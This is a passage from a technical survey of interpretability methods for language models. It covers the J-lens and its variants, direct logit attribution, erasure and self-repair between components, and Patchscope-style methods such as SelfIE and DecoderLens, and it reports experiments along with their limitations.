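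The replication also produced a new result in Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. Four of these tokens, with meanings such as "what does it mean" and "this sentence", appeared in the readouts of ambiguous sentences. On a line of verse, they appeared at the line break, shortly before "song" or "poem". Pushing the states away from these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls these findings preliminary. The researchers chose the test prompts because the tokens were prominent in them, and simply removing the directions had little effect.

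Nanda expects many false positives from the J-lens. The average derivative is a crude estimate, so some directions will be noisy, and a researcher can misinterpret a token even when it reflects something real. He also expects the lens to miss concepts that have no token of their own. These errors should matter more in interventions than in readouts, since removing an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error. He recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses quickly, then testing them with other methods.

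### A failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner in interpretability tested the J-lens on the two smallest GPT-2 models and got clearly negative results. The test used 60 new prompts and recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next. On GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank stayed between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the J-lens reportedly did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks given for that layer were 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would make it a narrow loss.

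A second test compared the log-probabilities that the J-lens and the logit lens gave to the next five tokens of the text, where the J-lens should have an advantage. The J-lens still did worse, by 8 to 9 nats at every distance on the small model. On the medium model, the gap was 5.0 nats for the first token and 7.3 for the fifth.

The code passed two checks. Setting J_l to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network to within about one part in a million. The first lens used 30 text sequences and a later one used 150, with almost the same result. A shortage of text is probably not the explanation, since few prompts were needed in Gurnee and colleagues' ablations.

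Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. This fits the reference code's practice of skipping those positions, since GPT-2 has massive activations at the first token. The logit lens still did better at every layer.

The choice of model and test limits what can be concluded from the experiment. These are small models from 2019, and GPT-2 is one of the models on which the logit lens works best, so there may be little drift for the J-lens to correct. Predicting the next token is also not the J-lens's main purpose, and the experiment did not test unspoken intermediate steps, for which Gurnee and colleagues found it most useful. The result on future tokens is harder to dismiss, although on the small model it came from a single late layer, where the logit lens usually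 works best. The author also relied on AI to help write the code.

Its finding about common words applies to any lens. GPT-2's output head adds a constant to each token's logit regardless of the state, and across 300,000 tokens of text these constants had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. A lens can therefore get a good average rank by favouring common tokens. Subtracting the constants changed the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of both lenses' earlier scores had come from the constants.

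Such scores can be misleading. Another version of the J-lens, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were generic, such as commas and spaces. The entries that were kept came from two of GPT-2's unusually large dimensions. A comparison of lenses by rank should therefore also include the tokens they return.

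### Which positions the average depends on

A J-lens averages over every pair of positions, but most pairs contribute very little. Yan and colleagues measured each pair's contribution in Qwen3-8B by what they call its energy, the squared size of its Jacobian:

```
E_l(t, t') = ‖ ∂h_L(t') / ∂h_l(t) ‖²
```

A small share of pairs held most of the energy at each layer, and the concentration increased with depth. The strongest pairs followed two patterns, which Yan and colleagues call "short horizons" and "sparse concepts". In the first, the source and target were the same position or close together, so the effect concerned the next few tokens. The second involved particular positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

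They also report that total energy falls towards the output. This comparison between layers is less meaningful, because the size of a Jacobian depends on the scale of the residual stream. *Gathered, Not Admitted* points out that a network can compute the same function with its stream at some layer multiplied by any positive number, which changes the Jacobian. Rescaling doesn't change the concentration within one layer, because it affects all of that layer's pairs equally.

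If most pairs add only noise, removing them should improve the lens. Yan and colleagues fitted several versions on the same 200 texts and tested them on six tasks, using two scores. One score counts the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept appears in the top ten tokens. The other counts how many consecutive layers, going back from the last, rank the correct next token first.

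| Position pairs used | Places showing the concept | Layers showing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| Later positions only | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Using the strongest 20% of pairs raised the first score by 18%, but the result for two-step questions fell from 16.58 to 16.35. Keeping only the strongest 1% made the average worse than using every pair, so the weaker pairs contain some useful information.

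The lens that used only effects at the same position kept 91% of the concept score. This is surprising if future positions explain most of the J-lens's advantage, as Nanda concluded from the original evaluations. Both results could be right, because Yan and colleagues did not include the logit lens. If the logit lens scored close to 17 on these tasks, future positions would still account for most of the J-lens's gain over it. Yan and colleagues describe their work as unfinished, and all the scores come from one model.

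### The R-lens and the J++-lens

The noise in early layers could mean that those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the J-lens fails to read what is there. The R-lens tests the second explanation. It uses the same formula and forward pass but changes how the backward pass computes derivatives, so that errors build up less over many layers. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a release of fitted lenses for eight open models, lists three such changes.

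The R-lens differs from an ordinary derivative in three ways. First, it treats the number that a normalisation divides by as a constant, even though that number depends on the state. Second, it does the same with part of SiLU, a function inside many MLPs that multiplies its input z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. The R-lens treats that factor as constant. At z = −2, the true derivative is about −0.09, because a small increase in z makes the output slightly more negative, while the R-lens uses σ(−2), or 0.12. Third, where an MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the state, the R-lens counts half of each quantity's effect. An ordinary derivative counts both effects in full, so raising both quantities by 1% raises the product by about 2%.

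The result is no longer a true derivative, so showing that it reflects cause and effect requires separate evidence. The developers fitted each lens on 25 texts, then tested both on five kinds of prompt, checking whether a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten tokens. The R-lens did no better on the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model (a type that uses only some of its MLPs for each token). It did better on all the others, and its advantage grew with model size, reaching its largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

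Concepts often appeared much earlier with the R-lens than with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in the sentence about Michael Jordan, "basketball" appeared at layer 4 with the R-lens and layer 20 with the J-lens. At "sushi" in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and layer 14 with the J-lens. At the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position.

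To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, the developers removed the intermediate concept's direction from the state near the end of each of 30 two-step questions. Removing the R-lens direction at all layers lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction on nearly every model. When the developers removed directions only in the first half of the layers, the two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions to this pattern.

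The R-lens suggests that the first third of a network contains something readable, but "Japan" at layer 2 may not mean the model has already worked out the country. Sushi and Japan often appear together in text, so the average effect of a "sushi" direction may include "Japan" whatever the current question is. The developers trained probes to find the earliest layer at which they could distinguish ten concepts almost perfectly. For landmarks, the concept appeared in the R-lens before that layer. The probes were only a crude benchmark, but we would also expect the concept to appear earlier if the lens were adding an association of its own.

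The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, changes the backward pass in a similar way and also changes the average. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how it works. A clustering algorithm sorts each layer's states into eight groups, and each group gets its own average Jacobian. The lens then combines them with one weight per group:

```
J++_l = w_1 · J_{l,1} + w_2 · J_{l,2} + ... + w_8 · J_{l,8}
```

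A procedure fits the weights so that the lens shows the intermediate step in questions where that step is known. For example, when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". A group whose Jacobian gives incoherent readouts receives a small or negative weight. The groups are used only during fitting, so the result is still a single matrix per layer and takes no more compute to use than the J-lens.

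These labelled questions make the J++-lens partly a trained lens. Good scores on similar questions would be weak evidence that it works, so a test on a different task is more informative. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++-lens to decode the weight changes in their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, it ranked a relevant token higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. The token was in the top ten in 11 settings. Results were mixed when the directions came from changes in the model's states instead of its weights.

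Qwen3.5-4B is also the smallest dense model in the R-lens release. If the new backward pass helps little on a model that small, the improvement may have come mainly from the groups and their fitted weights. The comparison doesn't show whether it did, because the J++-lens differed from the J-lens in several ways at once, including the number of fitting texts (64 for the J++-lens and 300 for the J-lens).

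## Applying the output head to single components and to weights

The lenses described so far decode a whole intermediate state, but the output head can also decode one part of a state, such as the vector a single MLP added. Direct logit attribution decodes every part of the final state this way, which splits each logit into the parts' contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the method as an extension of the logit lens. Researchers also apply the unembedding matrix to a model's weights.

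### Splitting a logit into contributions

Because the final state h_L is a sum, multiplying it by W_U gives one term per component. The only obstacle is the number s that the final normalisation divides by, which depends on the whole sum. But s is known once the forward pass is over, so a researcher can divide every term by that same number. With RMSNorm, a term x then contributes c_t(x) to the logit of token t:

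```
c_t(x)  = w_t · (γ ⊙ x) / s          s = root mean square of h_L
logit_t = c_t(h_0) + c_t(a_1) + c_t(m_1) + ... + c_t(a_L) + c_t(m_L)
```

Here w_t is the token's row of W_U. LayerNorm also requires subtracting each term's mean from that term. Its β adds a constant to each token's logit, and that constant belongs to no component.

In the toy model, the last block adds (5, 0) to the state (3, 4). The final state is (8, 4), and its root mean square is 6.32. Dividing both parts by 6.32 gives these contributions:

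| Part | "Paris" | "London" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before the last block, (3, 4) | 0.47 | 0.63 | −1.11 |
| Last block's update, (5, 0) | 0.79 | 0 | −0.79 |
| Final state, (8, 4) | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1.90 |

Since only the differences between logits matter, researchers often break the difference between two logits into contributions from parts of the model. The final logit for "Paris" is 0.63 higher than the one for "London". The earlier state contributes −0.16 to this difference and the last block contributes 0.79.

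The split can be much finer, because an attention module's output is the sum of the outputs of its parallel heads (plus a bias), and an MLP's output is likewise a sum over its neurons. For the smallest GPT-2, the full decomposition in TransformerLens splits each logit into 37,011 contributions, which come from 144 heads, 36,864 neurons, two embeddings and one term for the accumulated biases.

With so many numbers, it is easy to pick out the wrong one. The library's documentation splits the logit for "road" after "Why did the chicken cross the" into ten parts at each of seven positions, and names the fourth attention module as the most important. The code finds the largest of all 70 numbers, which is at index 5 (counting from zero), and then looks up index 5 in the list of ten parts. But the table lists all seven positions of one part before the next, so index 5 is actually the token embedding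 at "cross". The code should have searched only the last position, where the model predicts "road".

### Why the scale has to stay fixed

If each part of the toy state went through RMSNorm separately, "Paris" would get 0.85 from the earlier state and 1.41 from the update, for a total of 2.26 instead of 1.26. Separate normalisation also hides how large a contribution is. An update of (0.05, 0), a hundred times smaller, would still add 1.41, although its real contribution is about 0.01. TransformerLens therefore uses the stored scale for components, though not for the logit lens.

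A component's fixed-scale contribution differs from the effect of removing the component. Removing the update from the toy model leaves a final state of (3, 4) and lowers the logit for "Paris" by only 0.42, to 0.85. That drop is about half of the 0.79 in the table, because removing the update shortens the state and the normalisation then scales up what remains.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for every attention head in the smallest GPT-2, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. For each head, they compared the fixed-scale contribution to the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalised again. The average difference was 49% of the average size of that change, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

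They then fine-tuned the model to work without LayerNorm's variable scale, replacing one normalisation at a time with a version that divides by a constant and training the model a little after each replacement. In the resulting model the difference was zero, as it has to be when the scale can't change. Prediction quality fell only slightly. On a filtered set of texts, the smallest model's loss was 0.09 higher than the original's. But the fine-tuned model's internals are only similar to the original's, so an exact attribution in one may not hold in the other.

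The 49% reflects a choice about whether the change of scale counts as part of a component's direct effect, not an arithmetic error. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect with the scale held constant, which makes the attribution exact. Recalculating the scale gives the true effect of removing one component, but the effects of removing each component no longer add up to the logit. In the toy model, removing the update lowers the "Paris" logit by 0.42 and removing the earlier state raises it by 0.15, so together they account for only 0.27 of the 1.26.

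### Reading weights without running any text

An active MLP neuron adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activation, to the stream. Multiplying v by the final gain γ and then by W_U ranks the tokens that the neuron promotes. Oskin credits Geva and colleagues (2021, 2022) with this view of MLPs as memories that promote concepts. A toy neuron with output vector (2, −1) gives "Paris" a score of 2 and the other two tokens a score of −1, so a researcher might label it a "Paris" neuron.

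This label doesn't give the neuron's contribution in logits, because without a forward pass there is no scale to divide by. It also doesn't show when the neuron is active. In many recent models, an MLP multiplies two quantities that can each be negative, so the neuron's activation can be negative. When it is, the "Paris" neuron lowers the logit for "Paris".

The same approach works for whole matrices, which Oskin credits to Dar and colleagues (2023). An attention head reads a state at one position and writes a transformed copy at another, using two matrices, W_V and W_O. Placing these between the embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix gives a table with one row and one column per token:

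```
T = W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E
```

The entry in row t and column s is how much the head raises token t's logit when it attends to token s. Suppose W_O · W_V in the toy model has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and the embeddings equal the rows of W_U. Attending to "London", (0, 1), then adds (2, 0), which promotes "Paris". For GPT-2, the table would have about 2.5 billion entries. A similar table, built from the head's query and key matrices, shows which tokens would attend to which.

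Both tables assume that the head receives token embeddings. That is roughly true in the first block, but heads in later blocks receive states that earlier blocks have changed, so the tables are less reliable there.

Singular value decomposition condenses such a matrix into a few pairs of directions, one that the head reads and one that it writes, and W_U turns the written direction into a ranking of tokens. If W_O · W_V has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), both directions in the strongest pair are (1, 0), and the written one again ranks "Paris" first. But reversing the signs of both directions describes the same matrix, and the written direction (−1, 0) ranks "the" first. The top of the ranking is therefore no more meaningful than the bottom.

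Sparse autoencoders supply directions of another kind. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, called features, from a large set:

```
c = e + β_1 · v_1 + β_2 · v_2 + ... + β_k · v_k
```

Here c is the original vector, e is an error term, and each β is the strength of one feature. Multiplying a feature's direction v by W_U gives a list of tokens, as it does for a neuron. If a toy feature has the direction (−1, 1), "London" scores 1, "the" scores 0 and "Paris" scores −1, so the feature favours "London" over "Paris".

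Recent evidence suggests that many components have no good label in the vocabulary. Oskin's model should be a favourable case, because he trained its MLP units to respond decisively to specific contexts. By his measure, 78% of the quantities that these units compute from their input are clear, context-dependent detectors. But only about half of them decode to a recognisable category of tokens, even when a tuned lens corrects for drift. Those he couldn't name mostly concerned abstract concepts, which the model spreads over many units. His figures come from an unusual architecture. They also measure only whether a label exists, not whether it predicts what the model does.

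A weight may have a meaning in words even if the plain output head gives it no label. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded weight changes whose effects they knew, the J++-lens ranked relevant tokens higher than the plain output head did.

Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that a language model judged more than half of the active autoencoder features to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text that activated them. This finding concerns feature descriptions in general, not only those that come from W_U. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), who cite it in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suspect that some of these features represent content that the next block is about to remove.

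### When a later component erases the contribution

A contribution that one component writes may not survive to the end of the network. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four blocks. They tracked how much of a component's output b remained in a later state a with the projection ratio:

```
PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²
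```

A ratio of 1 means that the state contains the whole of b, and a ratio of 0 means that it contains none. (The ratio can exceed 1 if other components write in the same direction. For the toy model's update (5, 0) in the final state (8, 4), it is 1.6.)

Across 300 samples of training text, the output of one head in the first block, L0H2, kept a ratio of about 1 through the second block. The attention module of the third block then reduced the ratio to 0.12. Six of that module's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 91% of its output.

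To test whether these six heads were reacting to L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the states the heads use to compute what they write. The heads then almost stopped erasing, and the ratio stayed at 0.91.

In direct logit attribution, L0H2 and the six heads appear as separate contributors with opposite signs. Janiak and colleagues compared the heads' contributions to the gap between the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 texts. To isolate the erasure, they counted only the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2. The two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average. The sum is still correct, but L0H2's own entry greatly overstates its effect on the answer.

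They then built four prompts on which the attribution is misleading. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. The attribution gives the head L0H2 a large share of this preference. But when the researchers fed L0H2 inputs from 300 unrelated texts, its contribution barely changed, so it could not have been using the words about the cupboard. The contributions of other high-scoring heads changed a lot in the same test.

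L0H2 seems to write a nearly constant vector that happens to favour "bottom" and a few other tokens. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers would expose this, because a constant vector helps some answers and hurts others. The example covers one head in a tiny model, and the researchers chose the prompts to make that head look important.

Patrawala and colleagues looked for a broader form of erasure in seven families of open models. For every pair of blocks, they averaged the cosine similarity between the two blocks' contributions over about 100,000 tokens. In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of neighbouring blocks tended to point in partly opposite directions, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, with a similarity typically between −0.3 and −0.15. If two neighbouring contributions have the same length, a similarity of −0.2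 means that the second removes a fifth of the first. Blocks further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

This pattern develops during training. It was missing from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and visible after 21%. It is absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models, so attribution results from GPT-2 may look cleaner than they would in most newer models.

To test whether a block responds to the one before it, the researchers multiplied the earlier block's contribution by factors from 0 to 2. The next block's opposition to the contribution grew almost linearly with the contribution's size. They also used derivatives to measure how the next block changes the main directions in that contribution. It cancelled many of them almost completely and strengthened others by about half.

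They interpret this as one block adding several candidate features and the next block removing those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, the decoded output of a single block mixes features that will last with features that will soon be removed, and the readout doesn't distinguish between them.

### Self-repair

One way to check an attribution is to remove the component, which is called ablation, and measure how much the logit falls. Ablation measures the component's total effect, including everything it does through later components. Attribution measures only the direct effect, through what the component sends straight to the output head. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing an important component should also disrupt the components that depend on it.

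McGrath and colleagues found the opposite for most prompts and layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 blocks from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport. They removed one attention module at a time by replacing its output with its output on another prompt, and repeated this with 15 alternative prompts. They measured how each later module's direct contribution to the model's original top token changed.

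The later modules compensated in two ways. In one example, after the researchers removed the attention module in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed much more. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, also lowered it less after the researchers removed the component that had raised it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, the size of a module's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

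Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which might teach the network to cope with missing parts.

Direct logit attribution is still exact for the direct path at a fixed scale, but these results show how much it leaves out. Removing early modules had a large effect on the answer, yet an attribution table would make them look unimportant because their direct effect was close to zero. They work almost entirely through later modules.

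Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study to single attention heads and ordinary text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own contribution:

```
self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(head's contribution)
```

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. In Pythia-1B, over a million tokens, removing a head usually lowered the logit, but often by less than the head had contributed. The amount of self-repair varied enormously between tokens, from almost none to enough that the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

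Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, even though no attention module or MLP comes after them. (In Pythia, the attention module and the MLP of a block run side by side.) The cause is the final normalisation. If the scale is S before the removal and S′ after it, then with no other component responding:

```
Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δ(head's contribution)
```

In the toy model, removing the last block's update lowers the scale from 6.32 to 3.54. The two terms are 0.998 and −1.414, so the logit for "Paris" falls by 0.416, although the update had contributed 0.79. The difference of 0.37 counts as self-repair, even though no part of the model has responded to the removal.

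In real models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributes most. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Their summary describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The method of removing an attention head also affects the normalisation scale. When researchers replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M with output from other text, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens, compared with 100% when they used zeros. They recommend avoiding zeros or keeping the scale fixed during the removal.

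Much of the remaining repair comes from a few neurons that had been cancelling the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most active repairing neuron in the last layer often made up for at least 10% of the tested head's direct effect. But different neurons do the repair on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

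Rushing and Nanda suggest that some repair happens because several heads can perform the same task, and the first one's output signals to the others that the task is done. To test this in GPT-2 medium, they gave heads inputs they wouldn't normally receive. They multiplied one head's output by three and added it to that head's own input. The head then contributed less, as the explanation predicts. However, other heads contributed more after the same treatment, and heads that perform basic copying did not seem to be repaired at all, so the explanation can cover only some cases.

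## Putting a state back into the model to obtain a description

A researcher can get a model to describe an intermediate state in a phrase or sentence by inserting the state into a second prompt, as in the earlier example of the state at "UK". *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme for doing this.

### How a Patchscope works

A Patchscope uses a source prompt, which produces the state, and a target prompt, which asks about it. The procedure has four steps:

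1. Run model M on source prompt S and save the state h after block l at position i.
2. Apply a map f to h. The simplest choice leaves h unchanged.
3. Run model M* on target prompt T as far as block l*. This prompt has a placeholder, such as "x", at position i*.
4. Replace the state at the placeholder with f(h), run the remaining blocks and let the model generate text.

M and M* are usually the same model. In one example, the state comes from the last token of the source prompt "Diana, Princess of Wales". The target prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with "x", so the model continues with a description of whatever the inserted state represents. With states from the first two blocks, Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom. With states from blocks 4 and 5, it described a royal title, and with the state from block 6, it named Diana and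 gave the years of her birth and death. The last token's state seems to incorporate the rest of the name over several blocks.

No position in the target prompt can attend to the source text, so whatever the model writes must come from the state, the target prompt or the model's weights. Diana's dates may have been in the state, or the later blocks may have used her name to retrieve them from the weights.

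The logit lens is the special case in which f leaves h unchanged and l* is the last block. No blocks remain to run, so the state goes straight to the output head. The head works on one position at a time, so the target prompt makes no difference. Other choices give other methods:

| Method | Map f | Target layer | Target prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Last | No effect |
| Tuned lens | Trained affine map | Last | No effect |
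| Future Lens | Trained linear map | Same as source | Fixed or learned |
| Token identity | None | Same as source | Examples of repeated tokens |
| Attribute extraction | None | Any | For example, "The largest city in x" |
| Entity description | None | Same as source | Described names, then "x" |
| Ablation with zeros | Sets the state to zero | One or more | Same as source |

### The 2024 tests

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tried to recover the model's next token from its intermediate states. Their target prompt repeated arbitrary tokens in the pattern "token → token", which encourages the model to name whatever the state represents. On 2,000 texts and four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this method matched the model's top token more often than the logit lens did from layer 10 onwards. It also beat a learned affine map, with the largest gain, 98%, in layers 18 to 22. In the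 first ten layers, it did about as well as the logit lens, and the affine map did slightly better.

The comparison is uneven because the Patchscope runs all the remaining blocks, while both lenses skip them. The affine map also wasn't quite a tuned lens, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted it to the final state instead of the final probabilities.

Putting the state into a prompt made only of padding gave worse results overall than using the repeated tokens. So the later blocks can often finish the prediction from one state without the source text, but they need a suitable context. This doesn't show that the state already contained the prediction, because the blocks after the insertion can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out.

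In a second test, the researchers tried to extract facts about a subject. They took the state at the last token of, say, "United States" in a Wikipedia passage, inserted it at the x in "The largest city in x", and checked whether the next 20 tokens included "New York City". They compared the Patchscope with a trained probe on 12 kinds of fact, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The Patchscope did significantly better on six and worse on one.

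| Fact | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Food's country of origin | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| Category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

These scores make the Patchscope look better than it is. It was counted as correct if the answer appeared with any target layer, while the probe had one attempt. Half of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 examples, so the probe had little training data on those tasks. The test also included only facts that GPT-J could state when asked directly. A correct answer may therefore show only that the state identifies the country, because the later blocks can recall its largest city.

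The third test used the method to repair the model's reasoning. Vicuna 13B can name the company that created Visual Basic Script and can name Microsoft's CEO, but it may fail when one question combines the two steps. The researchers took the state at the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". They used 46 questions for which the model could answer both steps separately. The model answered 19.57% of them correctly unaided, 35.71% when told to think step by step and 50% with the Patchscope.

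The Patchscope again had many more attempts. Vicuna 13B has 40 blocks, and a question counted as solved if any of the 1,600 combinations of source and target layer gave the answer. The researchers also told the method where to divide each question. (The step-by-step baseline may have used fewer than 46 questions, because its score doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 46. Getting 16 right would be 34.78%, and 17 would be 36.96%.) The test still shows that the right intermediate state can lead to the right answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a rival to step-by-step prompting.

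The source and target models can also differ. Inserting states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B generally gave better descriptions than using the 7B model for both. This helped less with Pythia, because the smaller model already described its states better than the larger one did.

### SelfIE

In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method at about the same time. They worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 blocks. Their target prompt contains five placeholders, followed by the start of a reply that introduces a summary of the user's message. They put the same state into all five positions at layer 3 and repeated this for every token the model generated.

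The researchers tested the method with TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. Each text describes a series of actions that leave an object in a known condition. The researchers inserted the state from the last mention of the object and asked the model to choose between the true condition and a false one. It chose correctly in 60–80% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the low end of that range is only slightly better than chance. States from later layers gave better results. Overall, the method did about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

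Smaller models did worse, partly because they failed to follow the instruction more often. The 7B model gave an answer other than the two options 27.17% of the time, the 13B model 17.68%, and the 70B model 3.84%. When Chen and colleagues discarded those answers, all three sizes had similar accuracy. A description can therefore be poor because the model has difficulty with the second prompt, even if the state contains the information.

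They also used free descriptions to explain behaviour that has no known correct explanation. For instance, they concluded that a string of exclamation marks helped an attack succeed because the model took it as a sign of urgency. The descriptions fit this explanation, but the model might have written something equally plausible about a state that did not affect its output.

An experiment with edited weights gives stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to value humans above aliens, then edited one layer's weights so that the layer produced a state that SelfIE described in terms of equality. On 100 new scenarios, the share of answers that treated both species equally rose from 0% to 96%, compared with 1% when they chose the states for the edit at random. So, at least in this case, the descriptions helped them find states that affect the model's answers.

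### DecoderLens

Some transformers have two parts. An encoder reads the whole input, and a decoder generates the output while attending to the encoder's final states. Because no residual stream runs from the encoder to the decoder, the logit lens doesn't apply to the encoder. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, gave the decoder states from an earlier encoder layer instead:

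```
normal output:      Dec( Norm(Enc(text)_n) )
DecoderLens at i:   Dec( Norm(Enc(text)_i) )
```

Here n is the last encoder layer. The decoder's layers run in their usual order and receive a state for every input position, so this method replaces more of the computation than inserting one state does.

They asked three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, for the capitals of 193 countries. Some middle layers gave more correct answers than the last layer when the questions used normal capital letters, but the last layer was best when the questions were all in lower case. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter model repeated the question at layer 8, gave Bogotá at layer 12, produced a sentence about friendly Colombians at layer 16, gave "Buenos Aires" at layer 19, and returned to "bogota" at the end. The correct answer therefore appeared, disappeared and came back, though the encoder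 may have held the information throughout in a form that the decoder could read only at some layers.

A second experiment used a small model trained only to solve logic formulas, a task for which chance accuracy can be calculated. Each formula has up to five variables, and an answer can set each one to true or false or leave it out. That allows 3⁵ − 1 = 242 non-empty answers. On average, 29% of them satisfy a given formula, so that is the chance level. Outputs from the embeddings and the first two encoder layers were correct less often than chance, while outputs from layers 3 and 4 were correct much more often.

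Some middle layers gave partial solutions. One formula requires exactly one of "not d" and "not a" to be true. At layer 3, the output set both variables to false, which satisfies each "not" separately but breaks the requirement that only one be true. At layer 4, it set a to false and d to true, which is correct.

Langedijk and colleagues also gave the decoder random noise, and it still produced variables and truth values in the right order. A well-formed output therefore doesn't show that the output reflects the encoder's state.

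### Sources of error and controls

An inserted state can reach blocks that normally receive states from another depth. Chen and colleagues hoped this would do little harm, because every block adds to the same residual stream, so content might keep the same form throughout. Representational drift makes that doubtful. A state taken from block 30 and inserted at layer 3 also passes again through blocks that have already processed it. A learned map f can correct part of the mismatch.

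The inserted state can also have the wrong length. Suppose the next block adds (5, 0) to the toy model's state (3, 4), which makes it (8, 4) and gives "Paris" the higher score. If the inserted state is (30, 40), RMSNorm gives the block the same input, so the block again adds (5, 0). The result is (35, 40), and "London" still has the higher score. Later blocks have too little effect on a state that is too long, and their updates overwhelm the content of one that is too short. Rescaling the state to the usual length at the target layer would fix this, but not an error in its direction.

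Inserting the state at a later layer avoids some of these problems, but the tokens after the placeholder "x" can then attend to its original states in the earlier blocks. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. With states from the first six layers of "Paris Hilton", Vicuna 13B described first a kind of pasta, then Hilton Hotels, and then the person. From layer 7 onwards, it explained that "x" is a placeholder for a variable. If "x" ends the prompt, the first generated token is not affected, because the inserted state replaces the only state that the output depends on directly.

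Inserting the state late also leaves too few blocks for it to influence other positions. In SelfIE's TextWorld test, accuracy was generally higher when the state was inserted before layer 20. In the two-step questions, the best target layers were 6 to 16.

The most serious problem is that the model can produce an answer without using the inserted state. After "The largest city in", for example, it may name a famous city whatever the state contains. *Faithful-Patchscopes*, as cited in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), found that familiar word associations can override the information in an inserted state.

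SelfIE includes a measure that helps to detect this. For each generated token, it compares the token's probability with and without the inserted state:

```
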